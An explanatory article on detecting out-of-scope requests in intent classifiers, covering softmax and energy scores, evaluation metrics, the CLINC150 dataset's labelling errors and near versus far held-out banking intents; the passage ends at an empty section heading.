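# Detecting out-of-scope requests in text classifiers, and why requests close to the supported ones are missed

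## Out-of-scope requests and the scores used to catch them

A task-oriented dialogue system, such as a bank's chat assistant, does a limited set of jobs for people who type or speak to it in ordinary language. Most of these systems contain an intent classifier. An intent is the action or answer a user wants, and the classifier treats each intent as a class, so "what's my balance" and "how much have I got left" receive the same label and trigger the same code. The developers fix the list of intents in advance, but users seldom know what is on it and eventually ask for something else.

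Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, give the example of a personal-finance assistant. A user asks for a balance and gets it. The user then asks a question that fits none of the assistant's intents, but the classifier assigns it to one anyway, and the assistant returns an unrelated answer. When the user asks another unsupported question, the classifier identifies it as out of scope and the assistant gives a fallback reply. Out-of-scope detection aims to catch such questions before the assistant acts on them.

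When a system catches an out-of-scope request, it can at least give a fallback reply. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which concerns a system with tens of thousands of user interactions a day, also mentions passing the conversation to a human agent and extending the system's coverage. Another option is to ask a clarifying question instead of answering or refusing. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration with the bank ING, describes a method that computes for each request a set of intents that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If the set holds one intent, the assistant acts. If it holds a few, the assistant asks which of them the user meant. If it exceeds a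 cap (the recommended cap is at most seven), the assistant asks the user to rephrase or hands over to a person. The 99% applies only to requests like those in the calibration data, and an unsupported request has no right intent for the set to contain. An overconfident classifier can still produce a set of one for such a request, and the assistant then does the wrong thing without asking.

### Near, far and merely reworded

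A bank's assistant might support three intents: checking a balance, transferring money, and reporting a lost card. "How much is in my savings account?" is an in-scope request because its intent is on the list. "Freeze my card until Monday" is an out-of-scope request because no supported intent covers a temporary freeze. It is a near out-of-scope request because it comes from the same subject area as the supported intents. "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" comes from a different subject area, so it is a far out-of-scope request. Missing the freeze request would probably do more harm than missing the weather question. A customer who asks about rain and is told their balance will notice the mistake at once, but an assistant that treats the freeze request as a lost card report may cancel the card and order a new one.

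Whether a request is out-of-scope depends on both its wording and the list of supported intents. If the bank adds a freeze intent next month, the same request becomes in-scope. A detector therefore has to identify where the supported intents end, and people do not always agree on where that is. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected real first messages to three live chatbots and found that annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the labels, partly because some intents overlapped.

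A request can look unfamiliar without being out-of-scope. The assistant should answer "yo whats left in my savings acct" with the balance, even if every training example is in tidy English. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish semantic shift from background shift. Semantic shift is a change in the features that determine the label, and it occurs in the freeze request and the weather question because each has a new intent. Background shift is a change in other features, such as style or wording, and is the only shift in the slangy balance request. A detector that reacts to any unfamiliar feature will reject the slangy request and may well accept the freeze request, which differs from a lost-card report by little more than a verb.

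Terminology varies between papers. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) calls near requests "in-domain out-of-scope" (ID-OOS) and far ones "out-of-domain out-of-scope" (OOD-OOS). *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) also uses ID-OOS. Other papers use near-OOD and far-OOD. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) uses "out-of-domain" for every unseen intent, including near ones. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) prefers "out-of-distribution" and lists "novelty detection", "outlier detection" and "open set recognition" among the aliases. A table column labelled OOD can therefore refer to far requests only or to all unsupported requests. Background shift is also called "covariate shift" and, in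 the survey, "non-semantic shift".

### From a sentence to a score

A neural network represents a text by an embedding, a vector of numbers (768 of them in the models that Zhang and colleagues test). Texts with similar content tend to get vectors that lie close together. The network learns to do this in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from large amounts of unlabelled text; BERT and RoBERTa are two widely used pre-trained models. In fine-tuning, it learns from labelled in-scope examples, perhaps a hundred for each intent, which usually moves embeddings of the same intent closer together and those of different intents further apart.

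Ordinary fine-tuning does not determine where the model places "freeze my card until Monday". The request shares a word and much of its meaning with the lost-card examples, so the model will probably place it among them. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) describes how the regions of the supported intents absorb requests with similar meaning.

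To classify, the network computes from the embedding one number for each supported intent, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With f_y(x) for the logit of intent y on request x, and the sum running over all supported intents i, the probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x)).

These probabilities always add up to one over the supported intents, leaving no share for "none of these". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I lost my card on the train" gets logits of 6 for the lost card, 1 for the balance and 1 for the transfer. The lost-card intent then has a probability of 0.987. Now suppose the freeze request gets 3, −2 and −2. Each logit is 3 lower, indicating less evidence for every intent, but the lost-card probability is still 0.987 because subtracting the same amount from every logit cancels out of the fraction. The probability therefore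 measures how far one supported intent leads the others rather than how well it fits the request.

A detector gives each request x a score d(x), which is higher the more the request appears to be out of scope. The system rejects x if d(x) is at or above a threshold θ and otherwise passes it to the predicted intent. Some papers use scores that are lower for more suspicious requests and reject those below the threshold, which is equivalent.

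The oldest score in common use is based on the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The suspicion score is one minus this probability. They warned against taking the probability at face value, because a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a confidence of 91%. A threshold can still work with inaccurate probabilities if unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower maximum probabilities than familiar ones, as they mostly did in their tests.

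In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) replace the ratio with the energy score, −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)), which keeps the overall size of the logits. In the invented example, the energy score is about −6.0 for the lost card and −3.0 for the freeze, so a threshold could separate the two. Experiments would have to show whether real requests close to the supported ones also have smaller logits. The ratio and the energy score are both confidence scores in the broad sense, because they are computed from the classifier's output.

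Distance scores use the embedding instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun et al., 2022) uses the distance from the request's embedding to its k-th closest training embedding, without assuming anything about the shape of the clusters. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the request's embedding is from the centre of the closest intent. It scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, so a difference counts for more in a direction where the examples vary little.

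Distance scores avoid the cancelling that occurs in softmax, but they still depend on the embedding. If fine-tuning has put the freeze request in the middle of the lost-card examples, its distance from them is small by any measure.

The threshold affects which errors the system makes, and the available data limit how well a developer can choose it. Liu and colleagues set θ using only in-scope data, so that the system accepts a fixed, high share of it. Zhang and colleagues tune θ on a development set that also contains out-of-scope examples, maximising the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall. The second method gives a better threshold if future out-of-scope requests resemble those in the development set, but a developer usually cannot guarantee that they will.

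### Counting the errors

On a test with 1,000 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope requests, a system might, at some threshold, reject 50 of the in-scope requests and 90 of the out-of-scope ones.

Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejects: 90 of 100, or 90%. Out-of-scope precision is the share of rejections that are right: 90 of 140, or 64%. Many papers combine them in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall; here it is 75%. Plain accuracy on the question "in or out?" would mislead, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out for detection in general. A system that never rejects anything scores 91% on this test, and the detector with 90% recall scores less than four points more. Recall on the standard dataset, CLINC150, still varies a good deal, from 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa to 85.6% for the prompted language model Claude Haiku 4.5 in Rodrigues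 and Vas (2026), *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*

All these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the share of one class that the detector catches against the share of the other that it catches by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random out-of-scope request is scored as more likely to be out of scope than a random in-scope one. A score that carries no information gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1, though papers often print these as 50 and 100. The result is the same whichever class counts as positive. AUROC doesn't describe how a running system performs, because it covers every threshold and a running system uses only one.

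To compute FPR95, the developer sets the threshold θ so that the detector correctly handles 95% of the positive class, then reports the error rate on the other class. The choice of positive class strongly affects the result, and papers differ on it. Liu and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). FPR95 is then the share of out-of-scope requests the system accepts when it accepts 95% of in-scope ones. In the worked example, the system accepts 950 of 1,000 in-scope requests, so the share of out-of-scope requests it accepts, 10%, is its FPR95.

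Arora, Huang and He take the out-of-distribution class as positive and call the measure FAR95, for false alarm rate. Under their convention, the developer adjusts θ until the system catches 95 of the 100 out-of-scope requests, then counts the in-scope requests wrongly flagged. If 120 of 1,000 in-scope requests were wrongly flagged, FAR95 would be 12%. The two conventions measure different things and can give very different results, so an FPR95 reported without its convention is nearly useless for comparing papers. Podolskiy and colleagues report both versions. For an LSTM, an older type of network, with maximum softmax probability on CLINC150, the figures are 31.2% with the out-of-scope class as positive and 50.7% with the in-scope class as positive.

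### When out-of-scope requests are rare

Recall, AUROC and both versions of FPR95 stay the same, apart from sampling noise, if the mix of requests changes and the requests within each class do not. Precision moves with the mix. Keep the detector of the worked example, which catches 90% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 5% of in-scope ones, and vary only how many out-of-scope requests arrive alongside 1,000 in-scope ones:

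| Out-of-scope requests | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 20 | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |

In the last row, about five out of six customers who are told "sorry, I can't help with that" had asked for something the assistant can do.

Real systems fall at both ends of this table. In Arora and colleagues' test data for three chatbots, out-of-scope messages made up 42% of the messages for a mattress shop, 54% for a seller of fitness supplements and 72% for an online gaming company. The labelling rules raised these shares somewhat by also counting messages in mixed languages or non-Latin script as out-of-scope. Even so, precision would be a minor concern for these chatbots, because the detector in the worked example would exceed 90% on all three.

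In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a quite different case, a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. They examined six months of requests on which the classifier's confidence fell below its threshold, about 6–7% of all requests. After cleaning and removing duplicates, they had 3,030 utterances. Most of these, 2,138, were background speech or accidental activations. Of the rest, 731 were clear requests for things the assistant supported, and 103 were clear requests for things it didn't. Only about 12% of the rejections of clear requests were therefore right. This figure is rough because removing duplicates distorts frequencies, and the system's recall can't be estimated because the data contain only what it rejected. The data do show that the cases in the bottom rows of the table occur in practice.

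Larson and colleagues hold that recall matters more than precision, because a missed out-of-scope request gets a completely wrong response, while a needless fallback only prompts the user to try again. This is fair for a single request but less convincing for a system that receives few out-of-scope requests. There, a small gain in recall can bring many needless fallbacks, and a person with a health problem who hears the fallback twice may not try a third time. On 6,492 real utterances from their own system, Zaera and colleagues report 70% recall and 51% precision with a fine-tuned language model making every final decision.

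### Testing with held-out intents

Most labelled datasets contain no out-of-scope requests, so researchers make some. In a held-out-intent test, they remove some of the intents from the training data and use examples of those intents as out-of-scope requests in the test. In the banking example, one could collect freeze requests with their own label, train the classifier on the other three intents, and check whether the detector rejects the freeze requests. Hendrycks and Gimpel did the same with news topics in 2016, and the design is still standard. *Beyond the Known* (2024) keeps 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known, a share that Xu and colleagues call the "known intent ratio".

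Holding out intents takes little effort and is well suited to studying requests close to the supported ones. In a single-domain dataset, every held-out intent is close to the supported intents, and background shift is small because the same sort of people wrote all the examples. The difficulty depends heavily on which intents the researcher removes. Removing requests to freeze a card while keeping reports of lost cards makes the test much harder than removing balance inquiries.

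Xu and colleagues find that every method's out-of-scope F1 falls as the known share rises, and they attribute this to growing overlap in meaning between supported and unsupported requests. Overlap probably does grow, but F1 also falls because out-of-scope requests make up a smaller share of the test set. If every intent has equally many test examples, that share drops from three quarters at a known share of 25% to one quarter at 75%. This change alone would lower F1 from 94% to 88% for a detector that consistently catches 90% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones.

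Larson and colleagues object to held-out classes for a different reason. These classes form a few coherent groups, whereas real users' unsupported requests can be about anything a person might ask when they only partly know what the system can do. Larson and colleagues therefore had people write out-of-scope requests that don't belong to any intent.

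## CLINC150: a dataset of requests that no intent covers

CLINC150 contains 23,700 short requests in English, of which 22,500 belong to one of 150 intents and 1,200 belong to none. Larson and colleagues at the dialogue-system company Clinc published the dataset in 2019 without naming it. Their online repository notes that other researchers called it CLINC150.

The dataset has fifteen intents in each of ten domains: banking, credit cards, work, travel, home, utility, kitchen and dining, auto and commute, small talk, and "meta", which covers requests about the assistant itself, such as changing its language. An assistant that supported all 150 could transfer money, judge whether three-day-old rice is still safe to eat, and tell a joke about politicians. This range is closer to that of a general voice assistant than a bank's chatbot, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

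### How crowd workers wrote the requests

Larson and colleagues paid online crowd workers $0.20 per task. In a "scoping" task, workers received a topic and wrote questions and commands they might put to an AI assistant. The researchers sorted these by hand into intents. They then collected more examples of each intent through two other tasks, in which workers either reworded a given request or wrote what they would say in a given situation, such as needing to book a flight.

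Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. A team with a small budget could gather about 100 training requests per intent. Larson and colleagues put all of a worker's in-scope requests in the same split. People repeat their own phrasing, so if a classifier were trained on some of a worker's requests, the rest would be too easy a test.

Workers wrote some of the out-of-scope requests by mistake, when they were given a task meant for one of the 150 intents but wrote something that matched none of them. The researchers collected the rest through scoping and scenario tasks on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, keeping at most four requests per prompt for variety. A typical out-of-scope request is "How are my sports teams doing". The researchers split the out-of-scope requests by prompt instead of by worker, so that no prompt contributes to both training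 and test. They used 100 requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for the out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. The rest matched a supported intent, and only people who knew the full list of intents could spot them. At that rate, a developer who wants 100 usable examples has to commission about 145 and check each one against every intent. This is a good practical reason to use detectors trained only on in-scope requests.

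All the requests are in lower case without final punctuation, and the in-scope and out-of-scope requests were produced by the same kinds of task. Background shift between the two classes should therefore be small, unlike in tests that take their out-of-scope texts from film reviews or news.

### The 2019 baselines

Larson and colleagues tried three ways of letting ordinary classifiers reject requests. The simplest treats "out of scope" as a 151st intent and trains on the 100 out-of-scope examples like any other class. The second trains on the 150 intents alone and rejects a request if its highest intent probability falls below a threshold. The third is a two-stage system in which one classifier decides whether a request is in scope and another assigns an intent to each request the first accepts.

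CLINC150 also has a version with 250 out-of-scope training examples instead of 100. The table gives out-of-scope recall on the 1,000 test requests for four of the seven classifiers: BERT; a small neural network that takes sentence embeddings as input; the chatbot toolkit Rasa; and a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that here uses the words in a request but ignores their order.

| Classifier | 151st class, 100 examples | Threshold | 151st class, 250 examples | Two stages, 250 examples |
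|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.3% | 52.3% | 59.2% | 46.5% |
| Small neural network | 47.4% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 52.8% |
| Rasa | 45.3% | 31.2% | 66.0% | 37.7% |
| SVM | 14.5% | 18.0% | 29.8% | 32.2% |

BERT classified in-scope requests most accurately, getting 96.9% right with the 151st class and 96.2% with the threshold. But with the standard training data, it missed at least 477 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests. Rasa, when trained with the extra examples, had the highest recall of any system, 66%, but it classified only 90.9% of in-scope requests correctly.

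The weak results for the 151st class are not surprising. A hundred examples cover most of the ways to ask for a bank balance, but they can't cover every kind of request the system doesn't support. Adding 150 out-of-scope examples helped every classifier. Halving the in-scope training data also helped most of them, which Larson and colleagues take as a sign that the ratio of the two kinds of example matters. BERT barely improved with the halved data (40.3% to 40.9%). The threshold was less dependable with half the in-scope examples, and Rasa's recall fell from 31.2% to 1.0%.

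In the two-stage system, the first classifier had 15,000 in-scope training examples and 250 out-of-scope ones. To reduce this imbalance, Larson and colleagues either cut the in-scope examples to 1,000, which gives the figures in the table, or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples. The Wikipedia sentences raised recall for the SVM and two other classifiers, but lowered it for BERT (to 40.4%) and the small neural network (from 52.8% to 32.4%). Perhaps these two learned to tell encyclopaedia prose from requests, a difference in background that doesn't help on this test set, which contains only requests.

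The low recall with a threshold is probably due partly to how Larson and colleagues set it. They chose the value with the best validation score over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. The validation data contain 3,000 in-scope requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones, so a stricter threshold would have scored better only if it caught many of the 100 while wrongly rejecting very few of the 3,000. Zhang and colleagues' rule would probably have given a stricter threshold, with higher recall and more needless fallbacks.

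Larson and colleagues don't report precision, but we can calculate a lower bound from their figures. If a rejected in-scope request counts as an error, BERT with the threshold wrongly rejected at most 3.8% of the 4,500 in-scope test requests, or 171. It correctly rejected 523 out-of-scope requests, so at least 75% of its rejections were correct. BERT's main problem in 2019 was that it accepted too many out-of-scope requests.

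### Near for one assistant, far for another

Researchers disagree about how close CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are to the supported intents. Larson and colleagues describe them as similar to the in-scope requests in style and often in topic. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, also call many of them close to a supported intent. Zhang and colleagues instead describe them as unlike each other and easy to distinguish from the supported intents. Of the 100 they checked from the development set, four were about banking and none were about credit cards. They then built their own datasets, which support only banking or only credit-card intents, and used CLINC150's out-of-scope requests as examples that are far from those intents.

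These descriptions are compatible because they refer to different lists of intents. One of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests is "create a contact labeled mom". The dataset also has an intent for sending texts, with examples such as "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way". The contact request comes from the same subject area and even mentions the same person, so it is near the scope of an assistant that supports all 150 intents, but it is far from the scope of one that supports only ten banking intents.

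Zhang and colleagues' count therefore supports their own use of the requests, but it is weak evidence about the full dataset. They report no figures for the other eight domains. The number of the 100 requests that are near an intent on the full list could be as high as 40 if every domain had as many related requests as banking, or zero if every domain had as few as credit cards. The sample is also small. Finding four in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 10%, and finding none doesn't rule out a few in 1,000. The test set does contain a close credit-card request, "what is the cashback rate for my credit card", which Löwe and Silcock's system confused with asking for a rewards balance.

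The way Larson and colleagues collected the data also suggests that the out-of-scope requests vary in how close they are to the supported intents. Some are requests that workers wrote for a supported intent but got slightly wrong, which will often be close, while others began as topics on Quora and could be about anything.

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) use CLINC150 in a near test that compares requests covered by its 150 intents with its own out-of-scope requests. They also list the dataset as a source of far texts for a system whose scope is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet forum posts.

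Shaheen and Mendelson test two detectors that learn from in-scope text without intent labels. Their own tracks which internal features of a language model (Gemma 2) are active from layer to layer and flags unusual sequences. The other compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. AUROC ranges from 0.74 to 0.87 on CLINC150 and from 0.90 to 0.98 on SNIPS, where the system supports five intents and the out-of-scope requests come from two others. The out-of-scope requests in SNIPS may be further from the supported ones, since they ask about the weather or a restaurant while the system handles music, books and films. But Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the lower scores on CLINC150 to its breadth. Its 150 narrow intents cover very different subjects and activate overlapping sets of features, so few requests look unusual beside all of them.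 If that is right, a low score on CLINC150 can reflect the breadth of the in-scope class as well as the closeness of the out-of-scope requests.

Training on intent labels appears to help detect out-of-scope requests. *Redwood* (Larson and Leach, 2022) trained MobileBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on labelled examples of 451 intents from 13 datasets. The model's softmax confidence separated in-scope requests from CLINC150's out-of-scope ones with an AUROC of 0.921, even though it covered three times as many intents as CLINC150. The models and in-scope data also differ, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

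### Labelling errors

CLINC150 has a weather intent, but its 1,000 out-of-scope test requests include "Give me the weather forecast for today." Löwe and Silcock found this request while checking cases where their system disagreed with the labels. Larson and Leach report that BERT correctly classifies every request in the weather intent's test set, so it would very likely assign this one to the weather intent too. The scoring would count that correct answer as a missed out-of-scope request.

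Other test requests are labeled as in scope when they are out of scope. Löwe and Silcock list five that ask to change the name on a credit-card account but are labeled as requests to change a PIN. Three others, including "my report card was lost help!", are labeled as reports of a lost bank card. Presumably a worker read "report lost card" and thought of a school report card. Larson and colleagues gathered some of their out-of-scope data from mistakes like these, but they missed these eight requests, so a detector that correctly rejects them is marked wrong.

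Eight errors among 4,500 in-scope test requests hardly affect a score. The number of errors among the out-of-scope requests is harder to estimate. About 31% of the requests written for out-of-scope prompts were really in-scope, so the accuracy of the labels depends on how many of these the researchers removed. If they caught 95%, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 2% of the remaining requests would still be mislabeled, or some 20 in a test set of 1,000. With that many errors, a difference of a point or two between good systems would mean very little.

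The closest thing to a later audit seems to be Larson and Leach's work on their combined dataset. They reviewed all candidate out-of-scope requests and removed those that matched one of the 451 intents, but their count of the requests they used still includes all 1,200 from CLINC150. At least a few of these would likely have come into scope, since the combined dataset has three times as many intents as CLINC150, and the weather request was in scope from the start. They may have counted the requests before the review, or the review may have missed some. Either way, the review is weak evidence that the labels are correct. There is no mention of a corrected version in Larson and colleagues' repository.

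### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) still call CLINC150 a standard benchmark in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*. They report a result of 0.73 on it, against 0.52 for a baseline. The figure measures how well an uncertainty score identifies the requests that a system will get wrong, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so it can't be compared with recall or AUROC.

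Scores reported under the same dataset and metric names may come from different tests. Xu and colleagues report out-of-scope F1 on "CLINC150", but they measure it with a held-out-intent test. They give the dataset's size as 22,500, which counts only the in-scope requests, so they apparently never use the 1,200 out-of-scope requests that made the dataset new.

Systems have improved a great deal since 2019 on the original out-of-scope requests. *AutoIntent* (Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automatically chooses an embedding model, a classifier and a rejection threshold, and reports 96.1% in-scope accuracy and an out-of-scope F1 of 76.8%. BERT's recall of 52.3% in 2019 would have limited its F1 to 69% even with perfect precision, so this is a real advance if the test split is the same. Another tool, AutoGluon, which had to treat "out of scope" as an extra class,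 reached almost the same in-scope accuracy, 95.8%, but an F1 of only 48.5%. As in 2019, a system's accuracy on supported requests is a poor guide to how well it recognises out-of-scope ones.

Prompted language models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Rodrigues and Vas's test, do better still. Löwe and Silcock's system rejects 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones, giving 89% recall and 90% precision. Its language-model agents read samples of the unlabelled test requests and write a list of categories with descriptions, and then GPT-5-mini assigns each request to a category or to none. The agents are told that some requests will fit no category and that they should look for roughly 120 to 180 categories. An ordinary detector has labelled examples of each intent, which these agents lack, but it has no access to the test requests in advance.

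When Löwe and Silcock withheld the range, the agents produced 177 categories, and overall accuracy fell from 93% to 80%. The agents probably made categories out of some of the out-of-scope requests. That would be a sensible way to sort them, since the agents couldn't tell from "create a contact labeled mom" that the developers never built the feature.

A high score on the original set is good evidence that a system can reject a wide variety of requests without relying on their style, but weaker evidence of how it will perform on live traffic. Crowd workers wrote the requests in English, with one intent each, and 18% of the test set is out of scope, a share that few assistants will match. The dataset has been public since 2019, so recent language models may have been pre-trained on the test requests and their labels.

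A high score also doesn't show that the system catches near requests. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests were near a supported intent, and a detector accepted all 100 and rejected the other 900. Its recall would be 90%, slightly above Löwe and Silcock's, but it would still cancel the card of every customer who asked only to freeze it. Detecting this failure requires scoring near and far requests separately, as Zhang and colleagues did by holding out banking intents that resemble the supported ones.

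## Held-out banking intents: softmax confidence on close requests

A fine-tuned classifier can be almost as confident about a close out-of-scope request as about a supported one. Suppose again that a bank's assistant supports balances, transfers and lost cards. The classifier learns only from examples of these three intents, and training adjusts its weights until the right intent gets the highest logit. The word "card" is very useful for identifying lost-card requests, because people rarely mention a card when they ask for a balance or a transfer. Nothing in the training data rewards the classifier for distinguishing a lost card from one the customer only wants to pause. "Freeze my card until Monday" therefore provides strong evidence for the lost-card intent and almost none for the other two.

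Softmax compares the known intents only with each other, so a request that shares features with one intent and not the others gets a high probability for that intent. The table shows this with invented logits for an assistant with ten intents. The other nine logits are 0 in each row.

| Request | Highest logit | Highest softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | 6 | 0.978 | −6.02 |
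| Near out-of-scope | 5 | 0.943 | −5.06 |
| Far out-of-scope | 1 | 0.232 | −2.46 |

The first probability is e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 403.4/412.4. A threshold of 0.9 catches the far request and misses the near one. A threshold of 0.96 would catch both, but not every in-scope request has a highest logit of 6. A supported request in unusual wording might have a highest logit of only 4.5, which gives a probability of 0.909, and the stricter threshold would reject it.

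The threshold can catch an out-of-scope request close to the supported ones if it resembles two supported intents equally. With logits of 5 and 5, its highest probability drops to 0.487, which is below the threshold. But supported requests can resemble two intents too. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, which describes IBM's platform for building chatbots, gives the example of a customer who asks to talk to an agent about a retirement account. The right intent is "agent", but "retirement account" may get a similar probability, so a threshold could reject a supported request.

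### What the energy score keeps

The energy score is minus the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax fraction. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy score plus the highest logit. For the in-scope request in the table, that is −6.02 + 6 = −0.02, which is the logarithm of 0.978. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one example, an image classifier trained on animals and vehicles gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a photo of a house number, while their energy scores were −11.19 and −7.11.

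In the worked example, however, the energy score ranks the three requests in the same order as softmax. When the other nine logits are 0, both scores depend only on the highest logit, so any threshold on one score matches a threshold on the other. The scores differ only in how they space the requests. On the energy scale, the near request lies 27% of the way from the in-scope request to the far one, compared with 5% on the softmax scale. A histogram of energy scores can therefore look better separated even if no threshold sorts the requests any better.

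The order changes when the competing intents have different logits. Suppose the request about the retirement account gets 6 for "agent", 5 for "retirement account" and 0 for the other eight intents. Its highest probability is 0.72, so softmax ranks it as more suspicious than the near request, whose highest probability is 0.943. Its energy is −6.33, the lowest of the four requests, so the energy score correctly ranks it as the least suspicious. Softmax keeps only how the evidence is divided among the supported intents, so it loses the total amount of evidence, which energy measures.

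This doesn't help much with the freeze request. The highest logit dominates the sum, and the freeze request has a high logit for the lost-card intent because the classifier treats the word "card" as evidence for it. Any score computed from the logits is affected by the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that rarer kinds of input get higher energy. One can always define a density from the energy in this way, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fit that density to the data. It minimises −log p(y | x) for the right intent y. Adding the same amount to every logit for a request leaves this loss unchanged but lowers the energy by that amount. The training objective therefore doesn't determine the energy of any single request, and whether unfamiliar requests get higher energy has to be tested experimentally.

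Experiments on intents have had mixed results. In *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM on CLINC150 and found that softmax scores were concentrated at high values for both in-scope and out-of-scope requests. Replacing softmax with energy raised out-of-scope recall from 41.4% to 68.1% and in-scope accuracy from 87.2% to 88.7%.

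The gain was smaller with BERT. Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, report that AUROC on CLINC150 rose from 0.955 to 0.967. On SNIPS, where they held out two of the seven intents, AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.944, and FPR95 rose from 37.0% to 49.7%. They explain that SNIPS is easier and most methods do well on it. That may be why energy helped little, but it doesn't explain why energy did worse, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.979 on the same test.

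Neither experiment scores near and far requests separately, so the improvement on CLINC150 could come mostly from far requests. Liu and colleagues' own tests used images far from the training classes, such as textures and house numbers. *BootOOD* (2025) cites several large image evaluations in which scores computed from an already trained classifier, including softmax and energy, often stopped improving when the unknown classes resembled the known ones.

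### Two datasets with near and far requests

Zhang and colleagues built two datasets to measure the difference between near and far requests. The first, CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS, has separate tests for CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains. In each test, the assistant supports ten of the domain's fifteen intents, and the other five provide the near out-of-scope requests. Zhang and colleagues chose those five because they resemble some of the remaining ten, whereas most held-out-intent tests remove intents at random.

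The held-out banking intents are freezing an account, checking a balance, asking when a bill is due, asking for the minimum payment, and transferring money. The supported ones include asking why an account is blocked, asking how much a bill is, and paying a bill. For credit cards, the held-out intents include reporting a lost card and asking how to improve a credit score, while the supported ones include reporting a damaged card and asking what the score is.

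The second dataset, BANKING77-OOS, comes from BANKING77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank with 77 narrowly defined intents. Zhang and colleagues removed 27 intents at random and kept 50, although *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024), a review, describes the 27 as semantically similar to the supported ones. Many will still be close to a supported intent, because all 77 are about banking and several differ only in detail. The 27 include separate intents for a blocked PIN, a forgotten passcode, a card that doesn't work, a virtual card that doesn't work and a contactless payment that doesn't work.

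Both datasets use CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests as the far ones. The test sets have these sizes:

| Test | Supported intents | In-scope requests | Near requests | Far requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 10 | 500 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 500 | 350 | 1,000 |
| BANKING77 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,080 | 1,000 |

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, and ToD-BERT, the last of which had additional pre-training on task-oriented dialogues. They trained each model on five ("5-shot") or ten ("10-shot") examples per supported intent and no out-of-scope examples. They used softmax confidence as the score and tuned its threshold on the development set, separately for near and far requests, to maximise the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall.

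This procedure favors the classifier in two ways. A real assistant needs a single threshold for all requests, since it doesn't know in advance whether the next unsupported one will be near or far. The development set also contains near requests from the same held-out intents as the test set, so the threshold is chosen to suit those intents. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, contrast the strong AUROC of some detectors with the practical problem of choosing a threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

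### Recall and its cost

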